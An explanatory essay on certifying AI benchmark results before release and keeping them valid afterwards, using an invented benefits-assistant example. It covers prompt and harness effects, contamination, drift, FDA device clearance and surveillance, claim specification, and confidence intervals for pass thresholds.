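# Certifying AI benchmark results before release and checking that they stay valid

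## What a benchmark result claims and how it goes out of date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers, companies and governments use to measure and compare artificial intelligence models. A language model, which takes in text and writes text in reply, is usually given questions and scored as a percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and buyers and regulators may rely on them long afterwards. A certificate adds a named body's statement that a result met set criteria on a given date. The groundwork for such statements is recent. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on running benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

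A fictional company sells an assistant that answers questions about who qualifies for public benefits, which documents to bring and how to appeal a refusal. The company claims that at least 90% of the answers are correct, and that the share of correct answers differs by no more than 3 percentage points between questions asked in English and in Spanish. All figures about the company and its assistant are invented.

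### From test items to a percentage

One item in the maker's test might read: "I started a part-time job last week. Do I have to tell the benefits office now, or at my next review?" The correct answer comes from the official rules. Test software puts the question in a standard prompt, sends it to the model, picks out the answer from the reply and applies a scoring rule, such as one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The software then divides the total points by the number of items, so a model with 184 points on 200 items scores 92%.

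Those 200 items are the test set, which is only a sample of the questions somebody could have asked. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for a wider phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

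So people can use a score of 92% to make claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the model got 184 of these 200 items right, which is a matter of record. A stronger claim is that it would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. This is an inference, and a shaky one if the items were just the easiest to collect; only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used any random sampling. The claim that the model "understands benefits law" goes further still, and a certifier should not make it.

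A benchmark result also depends on the scoring rule. Exact matching, which 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks used at least partly, works for a number or a letter but not for a paragraph of advice about reporting a new job. A person or a second language model has to grade that kind of reply, and 17.1% of the benchmarks used a language model. Grading models make mistakes too, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to check their grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

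A score also depends on settings such as the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared how four public code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that their prompts and default temperatures differed even on this simple test. When Epoch AI varied both settings for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, differences of that size can arise by chance. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025) found larger effects across six models and seven benchmarks, where the choice of prompting method could materially change the leaderboard.

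Other parts of the set-up can change a score much more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for an older model, LLaMA 65B, on the same knowledge test. The difference came from the test software. For agents, which are models that work through a long task with tools, the software that manages the tools and the model's working context can matter more than the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a programming benchmark when they all ran inside the same surrounding software. Changing only that software moved Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 55.4%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports similar figures for newer models. Scores on general tasks varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points within each of nine models,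 depending on the surrounding software.

A benefits assistant that answers one question at a time is closer to GPQA-Diamond than to a programming agent, so its maker can probably worry less about this last effect. The choice of hosting company matters more. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and found this to be the largest source of variation. Some hosts cut replies short, some returned empty ones, and one ran a model at the same reasoning level regardless of the level requested. Readers of a published score can seldom check for such faults. In Batzner and colleagues' database, 98% of the rows have no usable information about where the model ran.

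### The model and the product

A checkpoint is one exact saved version of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People with questions about their benefits use a product, which in the invented case consists of a checkpoint, a page of standing instructions ("answer in the user's language, cite the rule"), a search tool over official documents, a filter for unsafe replies and the software that serves all of this to a phone. Any of these parts can change while the product's name stays the same. Developers also sell successive models under one name, as a release line, so even the model's name may not identify a checkpoint.

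A score for the bare checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to how well the assistant performs. It could be too low, because the search tool finds rules that the model does not know, or too high, because the standing instructions cause the model to leave out exceptions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, note that models are often part of larger systems and workflows that benchmarks do not currently measure. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) argues that in health care nobody can verify a claim of safety, consistency or fairness if independent testers cannot reach the system in the settings where patients use it. It calls for stable version identifiers and for change logs that cover safety and personalisation as well as the model.

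A small experiment shows what can go wrong when the tested system differs from the deployed one. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) put clinical questions to six models in English and in Hausa, a West African language. All six answered competently in English. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, also followed the guidelines in Hausa, but the smaller models that clinics with few resources can run did not meet that standard. The study covers only 128 responses and one pair of languages, so it does not show how well models would perform in Spanish, but it does give a reason to test Spanish separately, on the version that people will use.

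### Who stands behind the number

A self-reported score comes from the developer, who chose the settings and perhaps the test. It may still be accurate. When Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond itself, its scores agreed with the developers' own. But outsiders can repeat that test, so a developer who inflated its score would risk being caught. The maker of the benefits assistant wrote its own test and keeps the items private, so outsiders can't check its score in this way.

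In an independent test, someone other than the developer runs the items, so the developer does not control the grading. However, a tester with only a customer's access still cannot see what the training data contained. An audit is broader: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might use release records to establish that the tested checkpoint is the one on sale, without running any test items.

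A certificate is a statement by a named body, the certifier, that a claim met set criteria on a given date. The claim must specify the exact system, task, measure, threshold and conditions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, argues in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that a certificate requires an independent evaluation first. The International Accreditation Forum, until 2026 the world association for bodies that oversee certifiers, explained in *What is certification?* (2021) that the international standard requires the statement to come from a third party. By that definition, a badge that a developer awards itself is still a self-report.

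Clearance is permission or approval given before release, based on evidence gathered by then. The term comes from medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the agency compares a new device with one already on the market.

Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection of evidence about a product after release, with duties to act on the findings. This term also comes from medical devices. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *How do you define the terms used in this part?*, requires it to be "active, systematic, scientifically valid", so merely waiting for complaints is not enough.

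### Three ways a true result stops being true or useful

Suppose the benefits assistant scored 92% in an honest test and a certifier confirmed the score. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The same applies to the assistant's score. Engineers call it performance drift when a deployed system gets better or worse over time, and the remedy depends on what caused the drift.

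The most obvious cause is model change, meaning any change in the parameters, settings, instructions or serving software behind the product name. Suppose the maker, to cut its computing bill, adds a line to the standing instructions telling the assistant to reply in no more than two sentences. The checkpoint is the same, but the replies now leave out exceptions, such as the different income limit for a household with a disabled member, so some answers that used to be right are wrong. Anyone who quotes the certified 92% will miss this, because that figure was measured before the change. A rerun can miss it too, if the tester uses the archived checkpoint with the old instructions or if few test items depend on an exception. In other cases the maker may not know that anything has changed, because a hosting company can alter a model's behaviour through its own configuration, as the International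 Network points out.

Distribution change is a change in the mix of inputs the system receives, compared with the mix in the test set, while the product stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of questions about eligibility right but only 75% of questions about appeals, and the test set is 85% eligibility questions and 15% appeals. The score is then 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 75 = 92%. Now the benefits office starts to refuse more applications, and half of all users ask about appeals. Accuracy across all users falls to 85%, below the promised 90%. Rerunning the test on the live product still gives 92%, because the test set has the old mix. If the same shift happened only among Spanish speakers, a gap of 7 points would open between the languages, although the assistant handles any given question equally well in both.

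A new law also makes the result out of date. People start to ask about the new rule, but the test set still marks the old answer correct. If the maker updates the assistant to reflect the new law, its score will fall below the 92% it would have kept without the update.

Measuring accuracy on the questions people really ask, instead of on the test set, is difficult because those questions come without reference answers. Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality reference answers among the barriers to monitoring after release, and they cite research that finds such answers are often late, costly or unavailable.

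Contamination is a model's exposure to the test items or their answers, either in training or during the test. Suppose the maker publishes its test set so that outsiders can check the 92%, and the pages end up in the training data for the next checkpoint. That checkpoint scores 98% on the published items but 87% on fresh questions of the same difficulty. Rerunning the published test therefore makes a decline look like an improvement. The 92% remains true of the old checkpoint, which never saw the items, but it is no evidence about the new one. Exposure can also happen during the test if a model has web access and finds the answers online.

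The usual defence is a private test set, which is withheld from developers and the public. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, publishes 30 items and withholds 112, on the reasoning that published items end up in the next generation of training data and then measure memory of the test. NIST also hides test data from developers in a programme that starts with models that handle both images and text, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

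Comparing scores on public and private items does not by itself reveal contamination. *AusClinBench* reports that models scored slightly lower on its public items than on its private ones (68.3% against 72.0%), but states that this is not a test of contamination. The public items may just be harder. Keeping items private also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors or bias, and it does not address the other two causes. A private test set from last year still has last year's mix of questions.

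## Dividing the proof between clearance before release and surveillance after it

A certification scheme must first set how much a developer has to prove before release and how much can wait until people are using the product. Testing before release helps protect the first users, but it relies on selected test items rather than the questions people really ask. By the time those questions provide evidence, some users have already acted on wrong answers. Medical device regulators have faced this choice for decades, and proposals for AI often borrow from them.

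### How the United States divides the proof for medical devices

US law sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines what the manufacturer must show. Most Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need no review before sale. For a Class II device, the manufacturer usually files a 510(k) notification, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety. Manufacturers can often show equivalence with laboratory tests alone.

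If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification, and the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices so far have been Class II and therefore generally subject to 510(k) review.

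The benefits assistant's certifier could copy either medical-device route. Premarket approval resembles a test against the fixed threshold of 90%. A 510(k) resembles a test of whether the new version does about as well as the last one, which takes less work but can let accuracy fall over successive versions. Suppose the certifier tolerates a loss of up to 1 point at each comparison. If the first version scores 92% and its successors score 91%, 90% and 89%, each successor passes, but the last is below the promised 90%. A certifier that uses comparisons to save work should therefore keep the fixed threshold as well.

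FDA's duties for manufacturers continue after the sale, but most of them depend on something visibly going wrong. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. To get more than that, FDA can attach a study to a premarket approval, or it can order surveillance under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. An order is possible for a Class II or Class III device in four situations:

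- a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences;
- FDA expects significant use in children;
- the device stays in the body for more than a year;
- the device supports or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility.

Part 822 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations then gives the manufacturer 30 days to submit a plan that states the question, the method and the sample size, and gives FDA 60 days to review it. Under section 522, the surveillance must start within 15 months of the order, and FDA generally cannot require more than 36 months of it unless the manufacturer agrees.

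This timetable suits a hip implant better than a language model, since a developer may replace a model several times in 15 months. Waiting for reports would also work badly for the benefits assistant, because someone wrongly told that they don't qualify may not apply and never learn of the error. The certifier would have to arrange for experts to check a sample of answers from the start.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

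FDA has begun to ask whether this system fits devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. On its page for the paper, FDA says it is not announcing what evidence it will expect or addressing whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Formal policy may be years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years after that, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

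FDA has traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that, for generative AI, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this to be practical. Medicine has the same problem with doctors, who can't be tested on every patient they might meet. FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, with something like exams, then supervised practice, then continuing review.

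How much evidence a device needs would depend on its risk, meaning how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. Among autonomous devices, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

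The most detailed public account of the paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices through FDA review. Innolitics reports that advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is "just information", and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. By the same reasoning, "you must appeal by Friday" is riskier than a general explanation of appeals, and the benefits assistant could not lower the risk by adding "check with your benefits office". Covington notes that FDA does not say how much evidence is needed in each region of the grid or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

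The benchmarking stage would test the final product as configured for its users, not just the underlying model. FDA lists ten elements to test, and the manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, answering paraphrased questions consistently, and performing equally well across dialects and levels of literacy. Both missed emergencies and false alarms would count as errors, so a device that sent everyone to the emergency room would fail. The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

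Innolitics reports that FDA also names three weaknesses of public benchmarks: contamination, saturation (the best models all score near the top, so the test no longer separates them) and poor representation of real use. Contamination matters more under clearance than on a leaderboard, because an inflated score may decide whether a product reaches patients. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test data and run part of the assessment. This would help with contamination.

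The FDA accepts that benchmarks may miss problems that appear in real use, so a second stage, clinical confirmation, would add one or more of five kinds of study. From least to most rigorous, these are a retrospective test on real patients' inputs, "shadow deployment", conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial. Not every device would need a prospective study.

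Shadow deployment seems the most useful of these for the benefits assistant. Staff would keep answering the public while the assistant drafted replies that nobody outside the trial saw, and experts would grade the drafts. A few weeks of this would show whether appeals come up more often in real users' questions than in the test set, before anyone had relied on a wrong answer.

After release, the manufacturer might rerun the benchmark against the original thresholds, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The underlying model also needs monitoring, because its developer can update it without any decision by the device manufacturer. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways. FDA also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer would confidentially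 give the agency information such as the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with permission. But FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

### Trading certainty before release for surveillance afterwards

FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more reliance on monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points to older FDA guidance under which data from after release could fill some gaps in the evidence, but says that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. She also thinks that the new ideas for monitoring may need new legal powers, whereas the ideas for testing before release appear to fit existing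 processes. If so, FDA could relax its requirements for testing before it had the power to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies are exempt from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

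Whether the trade is worthwhile depends heavily on how fast surveillance works. Suppose people ask the benefits office 10,000 questions a week, and its phone staff answer 80% of them correctly. The certifier could demand a longer study, which would reliably expose a bad assistant but delay a good one by 12 weeks.

- If the assistant would get 92% right, it would give 1,200 more correct answers a week than the staff, so the delay costs 12 × 1,200 = 14,400 correct answers.
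- If it would get only 70% right, early release produces 1,000 extra wrong answers a week. Surveillance that exposes the problem after 4 weeks limits the damage to 4,000.

Early release then does better on average if the chance that the assistant is bad is below 14,400 / (14,400 + 4,000), or 78%. If surveillance takes a year to expose the problem, the extra wrong answers come to 52,000 and the break-even chance falls to 14,400 / (14,400 + 52,000), or 22%. A certifier who thought there was a one-in-three chance that the assistant was bad should therefore release it if surveillance is fast, but insist on the study if surveillance is slow.

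This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, which is sometimes wrong. Someone given the wrong income limit can apply again when the office corrects it, but someone who misses an appeal because they were given the wrong deadline may lose the money for good, even if the certifier discovers the error the following week. Surveillance is a poor substitute for testing when a mistake can't be undone, so the assistant's answers about deadlines should be tested thoroughly before release, regardless of the averages.

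### What industry and health care providers replied

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The commenters disagree about how the agency should regulate.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a way to think about risk but asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a device on them, because otherwise two manufacturers could describe similar devices differently. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between categories might lead a manufacturer to design its product around the boundary instead of the actual risk. It objects to the word "competency" and argues that a manufacturer should show how well a device does specific tasks under defined conditions, without implying that the device has a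 general, human-like competence.

The Chamber is right on this last point, at least about certificates. A doctor's exam result supports a broad conclusion because examiners know a good deal about how human abilities go together. Someone who can calculate a difficult dose can nearly always calculate an easy one. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, so a pass on the ten elements would be weaker evidence about untested cases than a medical licence is, and a claim about specific tasks is safer than a broad one.

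Innolitics argues strongly for accepting less proof before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It says a study before release captures one version and one test population, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The firm sells help with this kind of work, so it has an interest, but its point about the limits of a single study is fair. Its proposal for monitoring is less convincing. In 2024 it suggested that a leading AI model could generate test cases for each site, with automated reference answers compared nightly with the device's outputs. That might well catch an unannounced change to the model, but it could still miss a change in what patients ask, because the test questions are synthetic.

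Other companies want less prescriptive duties after release too. When FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and favoured a risk-based approach built on existing quality rules, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed was answering a different question from the one FDA asked in 2026, but a regulator that reduced testing before release and left monitoring to each company's discretion would weaken both.

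Someone also has to do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening", and she thinks hospitals should vet the tools too. In the benefits case, the maker can see every conversation, but the office knows which applications it refused and why. A workable scheme would need both kinds of information, and the certificate should name who supplies each.

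### Approval for the most powerful models

FDA reviews a device for a stated use. Some writers want a similar review for frontier models, which have no single use. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes approval regulation, under which a company may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Salvador bases the proposal on FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It would cover only the largest AI projects and require approval at two main points, before large-scale training and before deployment, with monitoring afterwards.

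The early gate has no close equivalent in a benchmark certificate, because there is nothing to score before training. An early gate makes sense if the danger could arise before release, for example if the model is stolen or used inside the company. An inaccurate benefits assistant can do no harm until people use it, so a gate before deployment is enough.

Salvador acknowledges several obstacles, including unsanctioned deployment, the difficulty of specifying what makes a model ready, unreliable experiments and the burden on companies. The comparison with medical devices is weakest on specifying readiness. A manufacturer of a glucose monitor can say what the device is for, and FDA can check whether it does that. A general model may both write code and give legal advice, and passing a test for one use is little evidence that it is ready for the other. FDA mostly avoids this problem by regulating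 the device rather than the model inside it. A certifier of benchmark results can likewise certify the assistant for questions about benefits without making any claim about the model's other abilities.

### The record of AI devices that FDA has authorised

The medical comparison would be more persuasive if clearance had produced strong evidence about AI devices. Published reviews suggest that often it has not.

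Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the manufacturers had reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. None of the 54 devices the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study. The summaries for 93 devices reported no testing at more than one site. When the researchers trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one hospital, the models performed substantially worse at other hospitals. Similarly, results from a benchmark with items from a single benefits office could fail to hold at other offices.

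*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the public documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their age, so readers usually could not tell whether a device worked equally well for different groups. Only 9.0% included a prospective study for surveillance after release, so surveillance was not, at least publicly, making up for the thin evidence at clearance.

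Both reviews relied on public documents. FDA may have seen more than it published, so it may have done its job better than the reviews suggest. But a hospital still has to choose a device using only what is public.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, but this is only a correlation, and a recall can mean a software fix instead of a withdrawal from sale. The early timing suggests that some of the faults could have been found before release.

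Most of these devices read scans or signals and give a limited range of outputs. Generative AI has almost no record yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by late 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI components, but none with generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a supervised tool from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the tool as a conversational interface with a fixed protocol underneath, which may explain why the counts differ.

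### How much to ask for before release

Opponents of clearance can cite this record. If regulators delay products and still clear them on retrospective data from one hospital, patients wait longer and get little protection in return. The delay is a bigger problem for language models. Suppose the maker of the benefits assistant replaces the underlying model every 26 weeks. A 12-week study of each new version would take up almost half the time until the next one, and users would have an older and perhaps less accurate assistant in the meantime.

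But the weaknesses in the record come mostly from not asking for particular evidence. A certifier can require results from several offices, separate scores for English and Spanish, and publication of both, all without a 12-week trial. Retrospective data are also less of a problem for a question-answering tool than for a scanner that changes a surgeon's decisions, because experts can grade the answers to old questions directly. They still can't tell from old questions whether people understood the answers and acted on them correctly.

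A weak clearance process does not make surveillance strong. Monitoring also costs money, and the maker has less reason to spend it once the product is on sale. A certifier can refuse to issue a certificate until it receives the evidence, but withdrawing one from a product that thousands of people use is disruptive and likely to meet resistance. The maker should therefore have the monitoring in place before release, including working access to samples of real conversations, experts under contract to grade them, and a written rule for what happens if accuracy falls below 90%.

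Before the benefits assistant is released, it would be reasonable to run the private test in both languages, check its answers about deadlines thoroughly and run a shadow deployment for a few weeks. Rare kinds of question, new laws and changes in who uses the assistant can wait for surveillance, because no affordable test could show in advance how the assistant will handle them. If the maker can't provide the surveillance, the certifier should ask for a longer study or certify a narrower claim, such as one that excludes appeals.

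## Stating the claim and testing whether the results support it

The private test can show whether the benefits assistant is good enough to release only if the maker and the certifier agree beforehand on what counts as a pass. Otherwise the maker can look at the results and then choose a claim to fit them. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise evaluators to write their hypotheses and endpoints into a protocol in advance, and suggest testing a locked version of the model instead of one the developer keeps updating.

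### What the claim has to contain

"Our assistant is 92% accurate" is not a claim that anybody else can test. A testable version needs at least the nine entries below.

| Field | Entry for the benefits assistant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The model file saved on 4 January 2027 | A tester may run a newer model with the same name |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, replies of up to 400 words | Different defaults give different scores |
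| Instructions and tools | Standing instructions, version 14; search over the official rules | A tester may score the bare model |
| Test version | Private test set B, 2,000 items | An easier set could produce the same percentage |
| Scoring rule | Correct only if the rule, any exception and any deadline are all right | Two graders can score the same reply differently |
| Intended users | Adults asking about their own benefits, in English or Spanish | Poor results for some users neither support nor refute the claim |
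| Threshold | At least 90% correct, at 95% confidence | No result counts as a failure |
| Test date | 11 to 15 January 2027 | Nobody knows which version of the law the answers should match |
| Expiry | After 26 weeks, or when any entry above changes | The maker can dismiss any later failure as out of date |

A claim needs a scoring rule so that testers count the same replies as correct. Suppose 1,840 of 2,000 replies state the correct rule, but 100 of those leave out an exception that applies to the person asking. A tester who accepts those 100 reports 92%, and one who rejects them reports 87%. If the claim has no scoring rule, both testers have followed it, and there is no way to decide whether the assistant passed.

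The claim should also state whether it covers only the test items (benchmark accuracy) or similar questions in general (generalized accuracy). NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models, uses these terms and notes that two models can differ significantly in the first without differing significantly in the second. The certifier of the benefits assistant needs a claim about generalized accuracy.

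Published results rarely come with this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. They based it on a review of 52 papers and refined it through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Each score gets a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark itself, a subset of its items, and the metric. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500. The card also flags missing settings and gaps in documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether other people's scores are comparable.

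Reuel and colleagues applied this format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases, so the missing settings may well matter.

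Evaluation Cards would give a certifier a good form to start from. But evaluators can leave fields blank, because the designers worried that a compulsory checklist would discourage people from using it. That is reasonable for a public database but too lenient for a certificate, so a certifier should refuse any claim with a blank field. The certifier should also make sure the form includes a pass mark and an expiry date.

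### Whether the test measures the right thing

A precise claim can still be based on the wrong test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the claim describes. For example, a written driving exam has good construct validity for knowledge of traffic rules but poor validity for parking skill.

For their review of construct validity, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. They narrowed these down with keywords and a language model, and then 29 expert reviewers selected and coded the final 445 benchmarks. Their main counts were:

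- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness";
- 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to;
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so these percentages are approximate. The last one is low enough that the imprecision hardly matters.

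Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with checklists, including defining the ability precisely, testing only that ability, and choosing items that represent the whole task. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

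The benefits test could have a similar flaw. Suppose the maker's staff write the questions, and each one states the person's income, household size and age. Real users leave things out. If someone asks "do I qualify?" without mentioning their two children, the assistant needs to ask a follow-up question, and a test made up of complete questions doesn't measure whether it does. The maker could add incomplete questions and give credit for asking, or it could restrict the claim to questions that contain all the relevant facts, which would make the claim true but not very useful to the benefits office.

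### How many items the test needs

Suppose the maker avoids this problem by drawing 500 questions at random from those the office received last autumn, and the assistant answers 460 of them (92%) correctly. An assistant that gets only 90% of all such questions right will sometimes score 92% on a sample of 500 by luck.

The Clopper-Pearson confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a model's true accuracy, allowing for luck in its score. If a model with true accuracy p answers n independent questions, the binomial distribution gives the probability that it gets k or more right. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which the probability of getting k or fewer right is 2.5%. For a score of 460 out of 500, the interval runs from 89.3% to 94.2%, so the result does not rule out a true accuracy below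 90%.

A certifier checking an "at least" claim needs only the lower limit, and can allow the whole 5% at that end. This makes the test slightly easier to pass, but 460 out of 500 still fails. If the true accuracy were exactly 90%, the assistant would get at least 460 right about 8% of the time, more than the 5% the certifier accepts. For 1,840 out of 2,000, which is also 92%, the probability is only about 0.1%, so the larger test does establish the claim.

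| Items | Correct at a score of 92% | Lower limit (95% confidence) | Correct answers needed to establish 90% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 184 | 88.1% | 188 | 18% |
| 500 | 460 | 89.7% | 462 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 1,840 | 90.9% | 1,823 | 92% |

Using fewer questions in a test of this kind mainly causes more good assistants to fail. It doesn't let more bad ones through, because the pass mark rises as the number of questions falls. An assistant that really is 92% accurate has less than an even chance of passing with 500 questions, so it is in its maker's interest to pay for 2,000.

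The choice of formula can also decide whether an assistant passes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report a standard error with every score. Its formula for right-or-wrong items gives a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.2133 percentage points. The usual lower limit is then 92 − 1.645 × 1.2133 = 90.004%, so the assistant that just failed now passes.

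This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it works poorly for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the true accuracy is still uncertain. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson needlessly wide. Wilson's lower limit for 460 out of 500 is 89.8%, so here it agrees with Clopper-Pearson. For a certificate, Clopper-Pearson seems worth the few extra test items it needs, because it never falls short of the stated confidence. Whichever method is used, the claim should name it before the test, so that the maker can't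 pick the formula that gives a pass.

Suppose the certifier also tests the assistant on 300 questions about appeal deadlines, and it answers them all correctly. The assistant may still get some deadlines wrong in use. An assistant with a 1% error rate would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of a perfect score, so the certifier can rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The certifier can't rule out 0.5%, because an assistant with that error rate would get a perfect score 22% of the time. If 1,000 people ask about deadlines each week, about five of them would get the wrong date at that error rate.

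The assistant would have to answer almost 3,000 questions without a mistake to bring the limit down to 0.1%. One mistake in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

### When 2,000 results are worth only 500

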